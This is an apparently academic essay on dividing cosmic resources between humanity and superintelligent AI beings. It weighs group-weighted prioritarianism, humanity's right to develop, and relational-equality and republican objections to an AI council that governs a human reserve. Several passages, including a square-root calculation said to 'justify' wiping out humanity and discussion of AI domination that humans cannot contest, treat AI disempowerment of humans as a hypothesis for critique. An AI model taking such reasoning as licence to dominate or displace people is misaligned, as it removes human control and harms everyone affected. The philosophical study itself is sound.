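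Hong supports the principle with three cases that don't involve AI. In the first, two equally qualified and equally well-off people apply for a job, and one belongs to a historically marginalised group. Hiring that person seems to do more good. In the second, a nature preserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year. A mall on the same land would wipe them out and give 1,000 humans 1 unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would build the preserve. In the third, two groups are equally well off today, but one used to oppress the other. Moving some well-being to the formerly oppressed group seems to improve things, although the total stays the same.

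People usually explain these judgements by appealing to diversity, biodiversity or justice. Hong thinks one idea, fairness between groups, can explain all three. With the square root, for example, if humans already have a million units and the bears would otherwise have none, a year of the preserve adds about 22 to overall value, while a year of the mall adds 0.5.

If a group's value flattens out as its well-being grows, splitting the group can raise overall value. Suppose a group has 1,000 units of well-being, and slightly oppressing its bald members splits it into bald and non-bald groups. If each group's value is the square root of its well-being, overall value rises from about 32 to about 45, which Hong calls ridiculous. To avoid this, he holds that populations containing different groups are incomparable, so creating a group never makes the world better. His slogan is "we are in favor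 of making groups happy, but neutral about making happy groups". He accepts the awkward consequence that forming a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

Under this principle, Hong can still condemn replacing humanity with AI beings. Humanity already exists, so a future in which AI beings replace it contains the same two groups as a future in which they live beside it. He can therefore compare those futures, and he concludes that "when the supers come, humanity should not be replaced". A future without AI beings cannot be compared with either, so his theory gives no reason to create them.

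### How the function fixes the share

Suppose AI beings get k times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and each group's well-being is proportional to what it holds. Humanity's best share, x, is the one at which shifting a little more to either group adds no value. If each group contributes the square root of its well-being to total value, the last unit given to humans adds 1/(2√x), and the last unit given to AI beings adds √k/(2√(1 - x)). These are equal when x = 1/(1 + k). The same method works for other functions.

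| Value of a group with total well-being w | Humanity's best share | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √w | 1/(1 + k) | 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.0001 percent |
| log w | 1/2 | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| -1/w | √k/(1 + √k) | 91 percent | 99 percent | 99.9 percent |

Hong himself uses the square root and the logarithm. The last row only illustrates what happens when value flattens out faster. Even there, with k at 10,000, AI beings have a hundred times humanity's total well-being.

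The logarithm gives humanity half whatever k is, because multiplying a group's well-being by k only adds a constant, log k, to its value. Maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product, which is what Nash's bargaining solution does. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains that Nash's solution deliberately ignores the unit in which each party's utility is measured, on the assumption that nobody can meaningfully compare one person's utility with another's. An even split is therefore practical, since nobody would have to find out how much happier AI beings are than humans. Oddly, though, humanity would get half even if AI beings were a billion times better at turning energy into well-being.

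All three functions belong to a family that economists call isoelastic. As *Eigenism* (2026) explains, prioritarians often use this family, in which a single number, p, determines how much priority the worse off get. The value of p is 0.5 for the square root, 1 for the logarithm, and 2 for minus one over well-being. For any given function in the family, humanity's share is the same fraction of the total whether that total is the Sun's output or the reachable universe.

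Humanity's share is extremely sensitive to p. With k at 10,000, it is a trillionth when p is 0.25, 26 percent when p is 0.9, and 70 percent when p is 1.1. Hong chose the square root because it is simple, and he describes his theory as a sketch of a family of views. He finds it striking that the square root gives exactly Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent when k is 10,000, but a different function or k could have given almost any share.

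Nobody knows what k would be. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts what share of digital well-being would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for it, ten years after the first digital mind. Many doubted that such minds would exist so soon, because they would require technical breakthroughs and companies would have little reason to build them. If AI beings were only as efficient as humans, k would be 1 and every function in the table would give humanity half. With the square root, humanity's share would then fall from half to 0.01 percent as engineers made AI beings more efficient, even if humans still needed as much as before.

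The square root also makes the loss of humanity very small. Suppose humanity would have a total well-being of 1 if it had all resources, and AI beings have a k of 10,000. Giving everything to AI beings then produces a value of 100, and the best division produces 100.005. Wiping out humanity would therefore be justified if it gave AI beings 0.01 percent more resources. They would lose that much by delaying their expansion for 500,000 years, at the rate Ord gives for the shrinking of the reachable universe.

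With the logarithm, a group with no well-being has a value of minus infinity, so even a tiny risk of leaving humanity with nothing would outweigh everything else. Hong's approach may avoid this because it counts the well-being of a group's past members. He accepts that one might therefore need to study ancient Egypt to know whether an Egyptian or somebody else should get a chocolate bar. Humanity's total can then never fall to zero, because billions of people have already lived. But the first digital minds would have no past, so they might at first have priority over humans.

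### What counts as a group

With the logarithm, each of n groups gets 1/n. If AI beings divided into a thousand kinds, humanity's share would fall from half to 1/1,001. If humanity divided into ten peoples and AI beings remained one group, humans would get 91 percent. The other functions have the same problem. With k at 10,000, a thousand kinds of AI would reduce humanity's share from 0.01 percent to 0.00001 percent under the square root, and from 99 percent to 9 percent under minus one over well-being.

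Hong replies that only some ways of sorting people create groups that matter. Nobody deserves more resources because their surname starts with K, and someone who demands priority as "a minority of one" is arguing in bad faith. He suggests looking for features that explain very large differences in well-being. Being human or being a super-beneficiary is such a feature. A thousand equally happy kinds of AI would presumably count as one group.

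However, Hong doesn't make this a requirement. He thinks Cantonese speakers in China can count as a group even if they are as well off as everyone else. If sharing a language is enough to make people a group, humanity consists of several thousand groups, and with the logarithm they would get nearly everything. Hong says we can't decide which groups matter without consulting our judgements about which distributions are better. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but someone who is unsure whether humanity should get half or a thousandth can't use the theory to find out.

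He also doubts that anyone could make every super-beneficiary its own group, because society would have to treat each one completely differently. This seems less reassuring for AI beings spread over 20 billion galaxies, because they could redesign their own minds and the expansion of space would eventually cut most of them off from one another. After a few billion years, there might be more than a thousand kinds.

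Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure diversity. If biologists reclassify one species as two, a measure that treats all species as totally different shows a jump in diversity, even though the organisms are the same. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes measures that account for similarity, so splitting a species into two nearly identical ones barely changes the result. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) explains that similarity can range from 0 to 1 and might be, for example, the proportion of evolutionary time that two species shared before they diverged.

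A similar correction could protect humanity's share. Suppose a thousand kinds of AI each have a similarity of 0.5 to one another and 0 to humans. Humanity gets a weight of 1, and each kind of AI is weighted so that its own weight plus half the combined weight of the other AI kinds equals 1. Together the thousand kinds have a weight of about 2, so if resources follow weight, humanity gets about a third. Creating more such kinds would never push its share below a third. But somebody has to decide the similarities, and a detailed emulation of a human brain might be more like a human than like other AI beings.

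Another solution is to make the parts of a group share its weight. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes how John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used this idea in 1972 for bargainers who are unsure what type of opponent they face. They required that the result stay the same when one type is split into two that share its probability. This led them to a version of Nash's solution that weights each type by its probability. Kinds of AI have no such probabilities, so their weights would have to come from something else.

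Each group's weight could depend on its population. Chae and Moulin's *Bargaining among Groups* (2004) derives a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its membership raised to a constant power, alpha. Suppose resources are divided in proportion to bargaining power between ten billion humans and a hundred trillion digital minds. Humanity gets half if alpha is 0, about 1 percent if it is 0.5, and about 0.01 percent if it is 1, which amounts to equal shares per head. AI beings could gain by splitting into more kinds if alpha is below 1 and by copying themselves if it is above 0, so no value prevents both.

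No alpha prevents both, so a fixed fraction for humanity also needs a rule about who can form a new group. The United States has such a rule for states, each of which has two Senate seats. California would gain two senators by splitting in half, but it needs the consent of Congress to do so. AI beings and humans could similarly agree on the groups before dividing anything, and require any kind that appears later to draw on the share of the kind it came from.

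### Whether groups matter apart from their members

When Hong adds up members' well-being to get a group's total, nothing can be good for humanity without being good for some human. But it still matters which group a person belongs to. If a human with a well-being of 50 and a digital mind with a well-being of 100 swapped levels, the world would contain the same levels as before, yet the swap would count as an improvement under Hong's theory as long as humans were the worse-off group. This violates anonymity, the principle that it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes anonymity among the conditions for calling a ranking "welfarist", so a critic could say that Hong has added a value besides well-being.

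The critic could also explain Hong's three cases separately. Perhaps polar bears are valuable as a species, and perhaps descendants of oppressors owe an inherited debt to descendants of the oppressed. These explanations would support different claims for humanity. For instance, a debt for past oppression would give humans no claim on AI beings that never oppressed them.

Weighting groups also does little to protect individual humans. If emulations of human brains count as human and use energy very efficiently, humanity's total well-being would be highest if the emulations took humanity's whole share and left the ten billion biological humans with nothing. Hong allows each group's total to be prioritarian, but his own argument shows that prioritarians would approve of replacing each biological human with several happier emulations.

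Hong raises a related problem for his own theory. In his example, a few extremely rich royals live beside a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the masses have the larger total well-being, his theory can favour creating one more royal with a merely decent life over doubling the well-being of all the masses. The ten billion humans could be the royals, and trillions of barely happy digital minds could be the masses. Hong considers measuring a group's well-being mainly by its average once the group is large, as Thomas Hurka proposed in 1982. He also considers accepting the result, because a view that always favoured the masses might give all human resources to insects.

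*Eigenism*, which AI Frontiers recommends as an alternative to utilitarianism, proposes that each individual should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. It doesn't use group totals. Humans would then have good reason to put humanity first, but AI beings would presumably be most closely connected to other AI beings. If each side should favour its own, the theory can't settle what the more powerful side owes the other.

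Groups might instead matter because of what their members need from one another. No one can have a school or an orchestra alone, however much energy she owns. Hong suggests that a human minority could be owed human schools and human-hospitable planets even if AI beings were no happier than humans. Needs like these can justify giving a small group more resources per person, but they support a claim to a certain amount rather than a fraction of all resources, because what a school requires doesn't grow with the total available.

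Giving humanity a fixed fraction requires the stronger premise that humanity and AI beings are two parties with a claim to the whole. If they split it evenly, each of the ten billion humans gets 10,000 times as much as each of the hundred trillion digital minds. A digital mind could reasonably ask why belonging to a larger group should leave it with so little. Humans could answer that, under equal shares per head, AI beings would determine humanity's share whenever they chose how many copies to make.

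## The view that humanity is owed room to develop without limit

Some people object to limiting humanity to any fixed share of cosmic resources, even half, because humanity would eventually reach the limit and have to stop growing. In their view, confining humanity to a comfortable reserve that never expands would take away nearly everything it had to look forward to.

### Stagnation as a catastrophe

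Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) counts two kinds of event as existential catastrophes: the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and a permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. People could survive the second kind. In what Bostrom calls "permanent stagnation", humanity lives on but never reaches technological maturity, meaning nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as is feasible. In a "flawed realization", humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that permanently limits it to a small part of the value it could have achieved.

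A reserve could cause humanity to stagnate or to fall short of its potential. If AI beings let people keep their hospitals and phones but forbade further inventions, humanity would stagnate, however happy everybody was. If they shared all their technology but gave people only Earth, humanity would be technologically mature but might achieve only a small part of what it could have. How small a part depends on how much people gain from extra resources.

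Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential is harder to apply. He writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These could be worlds without humans, without civilisation, or with a civilisation that survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A prosperous Earth is none of these. But Ord also measures losses of potential in relative terms, and people confined to Earth would have lost almost all the starlight in the reachable universe.

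In Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, Ord describes potential as an upper bound on what humanity might achieve, whether in just societies, well-being, knowledge or art. A reserve would lower some of these bounds much more than others. Far fewer people could live on one planet than in a million galaxies, so the bound on total well-being would be much lower. But the most just society possible might need only one planet. Some discoveries might require instruments bigger than the solar system, and people on Earth would have to learn about them from AI beings instead of making them.

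Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that "potential" needs a definition. If it means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything could reduce it, because almost every future keeps some tiny probability. She imagines a global dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. She thinks this should count as an existential catastrophe even though the best future is still possible. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On that definition, AI beings could not excuse a closed border by citing a 1 percent chance that they would open it one day.

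### What a small share limits

Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes what people would lose on a reserve where nobody suffers. Nesov argues that if superintelligent AI systems decide to keep humanity at all, they have no reason to do it badly. They would have no use for people, so they wouldn't exploit them as farmers exploit hens. The machinery for looking after people would take up only a fraction of the resources people already had. Life could be about as good as those resources allowed, with some problems left unsolved to give people challenges. The remaining harm is that humanity's share is small, because enlarging it would take matter that superintelligences also want.

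A small share would limit how far individuals can grow, as well as how long a civilisation can last. Nesov points out that a given amount of matter can do only a limited amount of computation, so people with little matter could never become as powerful as the strongest AI systems.

Growth would be severely limited on Earth. The sunlight that reaches Earth, divided equally among ten billion people, comes to 17 megawatts each. That is nearly a million times the power a human brain uses, but a single AI mind running on the Sun's whole output would have about 2 × 10^19 times each person's share.

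Lifting this limit would not take many galaxies, though. Nesov notes that only so much matter can be collected around one star, and that signals between the parts of a mind spread over several stars would take years to arrive. If the largest practical mind uses one Sun, giving every living person a Sun's output would take 3.8 × 10^36 watts. This is about a tenth of the Milky Way's starlight, and a millionth of Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent of the reachable universe. People who want to match the strongest AI minds therefore have a good reason to reject a share as small as Earth or the solar system, but not a share as large as a galaxy.

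No civilisation can last forever, because the reachable universe is finite and any finite supply of matter eventually runs out. Suppose ten billion people use 10,500 watts each, which covers a decent life and the light that grows their food. If they got their energy by dropping matter into a black hole, one Sun's mass would last them about 3 × 10^24 years, or some 200 trillion times the present age of the universe. Ten thousand times as much matter would last ten thousand times as long, or support ten thousand times as many people for the same period.

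If human energy use grew by 1 percent a year from today's level, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 3,100 years. In about 7,700 years they would need all the starlight in the reachable universe, long before they could get to most of it. So "room to develop without limit" can't mean unlimited resources, which AI beings don't have either. It might mean that nobody else decides where humanity stops, or that people can keep improving without using more resources.

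### Whether enhanced and uploaded people use the human share

The people who develop most might not stay biological. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* defines "the future of humanity" as all the later developments and minds that originate in modern human civilisation. In the distant future, these might include few or no biological humans, and many of the minds might never have been human. The definition excludes AI systems that are too alien, unless that civilisation would endorse them on reflection as a good part of its future.

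This definition is narrower than Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", but it makes the size of humanity's share depend partly on people's opinions. If AI beings held the galaxy and everyone on Earth came to see them as worthy descendants, the galaxy would count as humanity's even though no resources had changed hands. AI beings who were good at persuasion might win this endorsement easily, so it would matter a great deal whether people had reached it through their own reflection.

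Suppose a woman on Earth has her brain scanned and goes on living as software, still the same person. If the human share belonged only to biological humans, she would lose her part of it, and people would have to choose between developing and keeping what they own. If she could draw on the AI beings' share instead, humanity could enlarge its total by uploading some of its members, and the AI beings could reasonably object. The most sensible rule is probably to let her keep her part. She could use it for a bigger mind or for running copies of herself without taking anything from her neighbours.

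This rule would not work if Earth were the whole reserve. Her 17 megawatts would have to come out of sunlight that forests and oceans need, and if half of humanity uploaded and took half the sunlight, the planet would freeze. Most people therefore could not enhance themselves very far, even if nobody forbade it. AI beings could add another half a billionth of the Sun's output, collected in space. Everyone could then have 17 megawatts without taking any light from the forests.

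### Improvement without growth

John Stuart Mill argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that a society can improve without growing. Earlier economists knew that wealth could not increase forever, and they dreaded the "stationary state" in which growth would end. Adam Smith assumed that most people would live in pinched conditions in that state. Mill thought the stationary state would be a considerable improvement on the society he knew. He disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of people struggling to get ahead, and thought the best condition was one in which nobody is poor or wants to be richer.

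Mill argued that a constant population with constant wealth would have as much scope as ever for culture and moral progress. He thought technology could also keep improving, but would shorten the working day instead of supporting more people who worked just as hard. When the world had little more than a billion people, he believed the most populous countries already had enough to get all the benefits of cooperation and company. He feared that further growth would destroy solitude and wild places. If he was right, ten billion people on Earth could go on improving for as long as the planet lasted.

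AI beings who wanted to confine humanity would still have trouble citing Mill in support. He hoped that people would choose to be stationary long before necessity compelled them, but people on a reserve might have no choice. He also conceded that a country must not fall far behind its neighbours in wealth and production if it is to stay independent. Humans who stood still while AI beings kept growing would fall behind very quickly. The stationary state is much more attractive when everyone enters it, or when those who enter it are safe from everyone else.

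John Rawls reached a similar conclusion about what generations owe each other. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks how much each generation should save for the next, counting investment in machines and education as saving. Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle* divides his answer into two stages. In the accumulation stage, each generation saves at a rate that suits its society's circumstances. Once a society reaches the maintenance stage, with just institutions firmly in place, further saving is generous but not required. Rawls denied that a just society needs great wealth, and thought too much could be a hindrance.

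A chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Intergenerational Ethics* (2021) examines whether this principle is a viable alternative to the utilitarian theory of optimal growth. A utilitarian would have people keep saving as long as their successors gained more than the savers lost, which could mean growing until nothing was left to invest in. But someone who wants humanity to keep growing can't safely rely on utilitarianism, because simple utilitarians would give the resources to super-beneficiaries instead.

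If Rawls is right, people with secure and just institutions on Earth would not wrong their descendants by deciding to stop there. It doesn't follow that AI beings may stop them from going further. A woman who has provided for her grandchildren may go on saving, and a neighbour who empties her bank account can't defend himself by saying that the grandchildren have enough. Rawls was writing about what people in one society must do for their successors, not what outsiders may prevent them from doing.

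Rawls later gave another justification, which Picchio defends and develops. On this account, the correct principle is the one any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow. The same test applies to the generation that agrees to a reserve. People living a billion years later, with the oceans evaporating, would surely have wanted their ancestors to insist on a second planet or some way to leave Earth. Maintaining just institutions therefore seems to require a share that outlasts Earth, though not one that keeps growing.

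### Limits on resources and limits on development

AI beings could also hold humanity back without keeping any resources from it. Suppose they gave humans two million galaxies but forbade them to create any mind more intelligent than a human. Humans would have far more room than on Earth, but they might develop less than people who had one planet and could build whatever they liked.

AI beings would probably care most about one restriction, a ban on building rival superintelligence. In a comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov counts keeping the rest of the world safe from "humanity's foibles" as part of what it takes to look after people. Building a hostile superintelligence could be the most dangerous of those foibles.

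People might want the same ban for themselves. Nesov thinks the first AI systems to match human abilities might press for a pause on superintelligence until someone knew how to make it safe for weaker beings, including those systems. Humans have the same reason for caution, because a superintelligence that killed everyone on the reserve would destroy all of humanity's potential. A temporary ban could protect that potential even though it slowed development.

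AI beings' need for such a ban depends partly on the size of humanity's share. A superintelligence limited to Earth's sunlight would have less than a billionth of the power available to AI beings around the same Sun, while one with two million galaxies could fight a very long war. AI beings might therefore offer humans a choice between a small share with few restrictions and a large share with inspectors. Even a small share would carry some risk, since a superintelligence on Earth could secretly launch a probe that copied itself around an undefended star.

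Even a justified ban should be no broader than the danger requires. AI beings could inspect the largest computers and still leave people free to cure ageing or improve their memories. Forbidding all enhancement because some enhanced minds might be dangerous would be like forbidding chemistry because of poison gas. The ban should also end when the danger does. If people found a reliable way to build a peaceful superintelligence, AI beings who still prohibited it would be protecting their lead, since it would not threaten their safety.

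### Whether potential gives anyone a claim

Unfulfilled potential gives people a reason to want more, but wanting something doesn't usually oblige others to provide it. A gifted violinist might play better on a Stradivarius, but its owner doesn't have to give it to her.

In a 2019 talk, Ord gave five reasons to protect humanity from existential catastrophe, and most of them would not oblige AI beings to give humans more than a peaceful Earth. One is the immediate toll on people alive at the time, but nobody dies on the reserve. Two others are that humanity would fail the ancestors who built what we have inherited and would show a staggering lack of prudence and patience, but those would be humanity's own failings. A fourth is that humans may be the only beings who can deliberately shape the future toward what is good, which would stop being true if AI beings could do it too. That leaves the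 reason he finds most inspiring, which is all the flourishing that could lie ahead.

It is not obvious who could complain about losing that flourishing. Greaves argues that replacing humans with another intelligent and sentient species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. AI beings could say that the galaxies will be full of flourishing anyway. The humans who would otherwise have lived there will never exist, so perhaps nobody wrongs them. A review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books calls Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete, and notes that when Ord was younger he sometimes took comfort in the thought that merely possible people can't suffer.

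Other writers who want more for humanity mostly address humans. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists both extinction and permanent disempowerment as catastrophes to avoid, and argues that improving the futures in which we avoid such catastrophes is about as high a priority as avoiding them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity could get much more than a sliver of the universe if it waited, perhaps for 1,000 years, before setting off an intelligence explosion. These are reasons for people not to give the galaxies away, but they don't show that AI beings who already had the galaxies would have to give them back.

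People who do exist can object on their own behalf. Ord compares present-day humanity to an infant with a vast adulthood ahead of it. In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right not to have their parents close off important options before they are old enough to choose. Parents who drugged their son to keep him a contented four-year-old forever would wrong him terribly, even if he never complained. If AI beings kept every generation from learning how to leave Earth or change their own minds, each person born under those limits would have a similar complaint.

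A child's right to an open future doesn't require the neighbours to pay for every career she might choose. Applied to humanity, the comparison supports a strong claim against bans on development and a much weaker claim to more galaxies. The claim to galaxies is stronger if people could have reached them on their own, because others who take them are then closing off an option more than declining to give a gift.

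People also need time to find out what they want. Ord proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes as long as it needs to work out which future would be best. By the time people on Earth had finished, AI beings might have settled every galaxy. If the AI beings left 0.01 percent of the reachable universe unsettled for 10,000 years, the expansion of space would put only about two millionths of that reserve out of reach. If people then decided, as Mill hoped, that they would rather stop growing, the AI beings could settle the rest.

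## The objection that a reserve leaves humans unequal and unfree

Suppose AI beings give humanity two million galaxies, cure its diseases and let people study whatever they like. A council of AI beings can overrule any human law, but it has never done so and promises it never will. Some philosophers think these people would still have a serious complaint, and that another million galaxies would not answer it. Relational egalitarians would object that humans rank below the AI beings. Philosophers in the republican tradition would object that humans are unfree because everything they have depends on the council's goodwill.

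### What is wrong with ranking below others

Relational equality is the ideal that people stand to one another as equals, whatever each of them holds. Elizabeth Anderson defends it in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), an attack on what she calls luck egalitarianism. Arneson (1999), commenting on her essay, says luck egalitarians want to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. Anderson thinks this insults the people it is supposed to help. She imagines a government board that sends untalented people money and writes to tell them that others place little value on what they can produce, so people with superior abilities will share what they have made.

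AI beings could send humans the same letter. Otsuka's rule would give each human far more resources than a digital mind, but only because human bodies are so bad at turning resources into well-being. Anderson would ask instead whether anyone exploits humans, ignores them or treats them as inferior. She thinks everyone should have what they need to function as an equal citizen, and she is much less concerned about differences in wealth beyond that.

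Samuel Scheffler also thinks equality is mainly about relationships. In "The Practice of Equality" (2015), he describes an equal relationship as one in which each party gives the other's equally important interests the same weight as its own in decisions that affect them both. This standard would rule out a council that put its own convenience first, but it might not get humans more resources. If a watt matters 10,000 times as much to a super-beneficiary as to a human, giving equal interests equal weight could mean giving most of the watts to the super-beneficiary. Scheffler is mainly concerned with people who share a society or a personal relationship, and humans on a distant reserve might share neither with AI beings.

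Kolodny's version of the complaint doesn't depend on a shared relationship. *The Pecking Order* (Kolodny 2023) argues that people have claims against inferiority, meaning claims not to be set beneath others in a social hierarchy. In a review of the book, Wilson (2024) explains that these claims hold even between people who will never have an equal relationship. Humans could therefore object to ranking below AI beings they never meet.

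In his main argument, Kolodny imagines an ideal state that improves everyone's life as much as it should and uses force only to defend people's rights. Many people think even this state would have to justify its power over them. Kolodny concludes that they must be objecting to something besides poor treatment or violated rights. He thinks they object to the hierarchy itself, because the people who run the state have power and authority over everyone else. Humans could make the same objection to the council, even if it were ideal in the same way.

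Not every inequality of power is objectionable. A surgeon has complete power over an anaesthetised patient, but only for a few hours, for one purpose, and after the patient has agreed. Kolodny calls features like these "tempering factors". A person born on the reserve would be under the council's power for life, with no way to leave. The council could still temper the hierarchy by keeping no more discretion than its job required, or by giving everyone under its authority an equal chance to influence it.

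Equal influence would do little for humanity as a whole. If ten billion humans voted alongside a hundred trillion digital minds, humans would have about 0.01 percent of the votes and would lose whenever the two groups disagreed. *Hierarchy and Anarchy* argues that Kolodny neglects a "collective inferiority complaint", which humanity might have in this case even though each human had the same vote as each digital mind. Letting only humans elect the council might not be enough either. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, points out that a slave who helps a million others choose their next master is still a slave, though he thinks Kolodny can reply that equal influence is only one of several conditions.

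It is less obvious that Kolodny's claims apply to AI beings at all. In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), he describes them as claims against inferiority to "another natural individual". But he seems to use this phrase to contrast individuals with institutions such as the state, which he says is just other people. A digital mind with its own interests and judgments is an individual in this sense, even though somebody built it. If the council were a machine with no mind, people might resent its decisions, but it is hard to see whom they would be inferior to.

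Sharp's more serious criticism is that Kolodny never identifies the human interest that hierarchy damages. Claims to better treatment rest on familiar interests, such as leading a flourishing life, but Kolodny treats claims against inferiority as basic. If hierarchies are bad only because they make people oppressed or ashamed, the happy and confident people on the reserve have no complaint. Kolodny replies that we would then have to give up many ordinary beliefs about discrimination, corruption and the state. This is a good reason to take his view seriously, though someone could accept those beliefs about human societies without being sure that they extend to AI beings.

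### The kindly master

Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses it. Philip Pettit made it central to his theory of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). He thinks the more familiar view, that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want, gives the wrong answer about a slave with a kindly master. The master might let the slave marry, travel and run a business for forty years, but he could change his mind at any time, so the slave does all these things only with the master's permission.

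According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A tax collector interferes with people by taking their money, but she need not dominate them if they can challenge her in court and vote to change the law. A master who never interferes still dominates his slave, because the slave has no such control over him.

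Unused power can also change what people do. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, points out that a slave will probably act as his master wishes if he expects the master to step in otherwise. The master then controls him without doing anything. On the reserve, newspapers might drop articles that criticised the council, and parliaments might avoid laws it would dislike. The council could affect every important decision this way without leaving any record of interference.

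Some people might trust the council so completely that they never changed their behaviour to please it. Pettit would say they were unfree too, which is harder to accept because the council's power would make no visible difference to their lives. A republican can reply that they are like a woman whose husband has the legal right to lock her in the house. She has reason to want the law changed even if she is certain he would never lock her in.

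### Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owners were. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in three premises:

1. People should want to be free.
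2. If people should want to be free, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. If they should want nothing to dominate them, they should hope that no friendly superintelligent AI ever exists.

Together these imply that people should hope no such AI ever exists.

Few people reject the first premise outright, and Pettit adds that justice and democracy depend on freedom. The second seems to follow from Pettit's definition of freedom as non-domination, at least if wanting to be free means wanting to be completely free. Sparrow spends most of his paper on the third. He has to show that an AI would dominate people even if it cared about them, and he considers several reasons to think it wouldn't dominate them.

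One defence is that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Another defence is that the AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it. He thinks this would help only if its power were "hostage to reason". That requires a government to justify its decisions in terms citizens accept, and it requires citizens to be able to stop the government when they aren't convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that was clever enough to defeat every attempt.

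A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone wouldn't satisfy Sparrow either, because the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that such a machine would be an agent. He also worries that its fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from what people wanted.

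If AI beings have moral status, controlling their desires could wrong them too. Designers who made sure AI beings could never want to refuse a human request would have at least as much power over them as a master has over a slave. Sparrow himself sees a deep tension between the freedom of AI and the freedom of humans.

His standard also seems stricter than Pettit's, which requires only that people can "more or less effectively" contest a decision. Citizens of a democracy can't rule out a military coup. They rely on courts, rival officers and soldiers who would refuse to take part. AI beings might restrain one another in a similar way. That would make humans safer, but they would depend heavily on some AI beings taking their side.

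Kolodny raises a different problem for the third premise. If the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, nobody is ever free, because any ten of a person's neighbours could lock her in a cellar. He thinks people who worry about the power of others are really worried about being subordinate to them. A republican could answer that ten neighbours who have made no plans are not yet a group that can act. The council differs from the neighbours because it is already organised and can act whenever it likes.

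Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humans, but points out that God, as many philosophers understand the term, would too. A perfectly good God would interfere only for good reasons, but people couldn't remove God from power. God would also fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks that people who do want God to exist should reject the first premise.

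Luck supports this with two imaginary futures. In both, technology makes humans decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or is close to building it. In one, their own AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, the AI stops them. The second future is clearly better, although its AI dominates humans. He concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons.

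Luck presents this as a change to the first premise, which is correct if "free" means completely free. If the premise is only that freedom is worth wanting, he accepts it and is denying the second premise, because people can want freedom and still accept some domination for the sake of something more important. Either way, he doesn't deny that humans would be dominated, so his reply gives them a reason to put up with some domination but doesn't show that they would be free.

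Luck's example also doesn't justify a council that can overrule any law. A council could stop people from attacking aliens without also having the power to close schools. On Pettit's account, a court with the power to prevent such attacks might not dominate anyone if it acted under strict rules that humans could challenge.

Luck also compares a friendly AI to parents, citing Anca Gheaus's argument that raising children well requires parents to have some uncontrolled power over them. But parents' power normally ends when their children grow up, while humans would never outgrow the council. Luck doesn't claim that humans are too immature to govern themselves, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate them.

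Sparrow concludes that people should think again about building superintelligence. This advice comes too late for humans who already share the universe with AI beings. Those humans can't reasonably ask beings with moral status to stop existing, but they can ask them to accept enforceable limits on their power.

### Whether beings of very unequal ability can be equals

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that better institutions alone could free humans from domination by a superintelligent authority. Rost argues that theories of government assume rulers and their subjects have roughly comparable minds. People must be able to follow their rulers' reasons and recognise when interference is arbitrary. If humans cannot follow AI beings' reasoning, they may have a formal right to object without knowing when to use it.

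Rost tests an imagined superintelligent authority against six conditions, including accountability, non-domination and the possibility of shutting it down, and finds that it fails four. Careful design might fix two of the failures, by limiting the authority's scope and making it more resilient. Rost thinks the other two, that citizens can't understand its reasons and that it dominates them, require new moral theory. The usual safeguards would also tend to fail together. If a parliament misses a central bank's mistake, a court or a journalist may still find it. But parliaments, courts and journalists would all have trouble understanding a superintelligence, and might even have to ask it to explain the evidence against itself.

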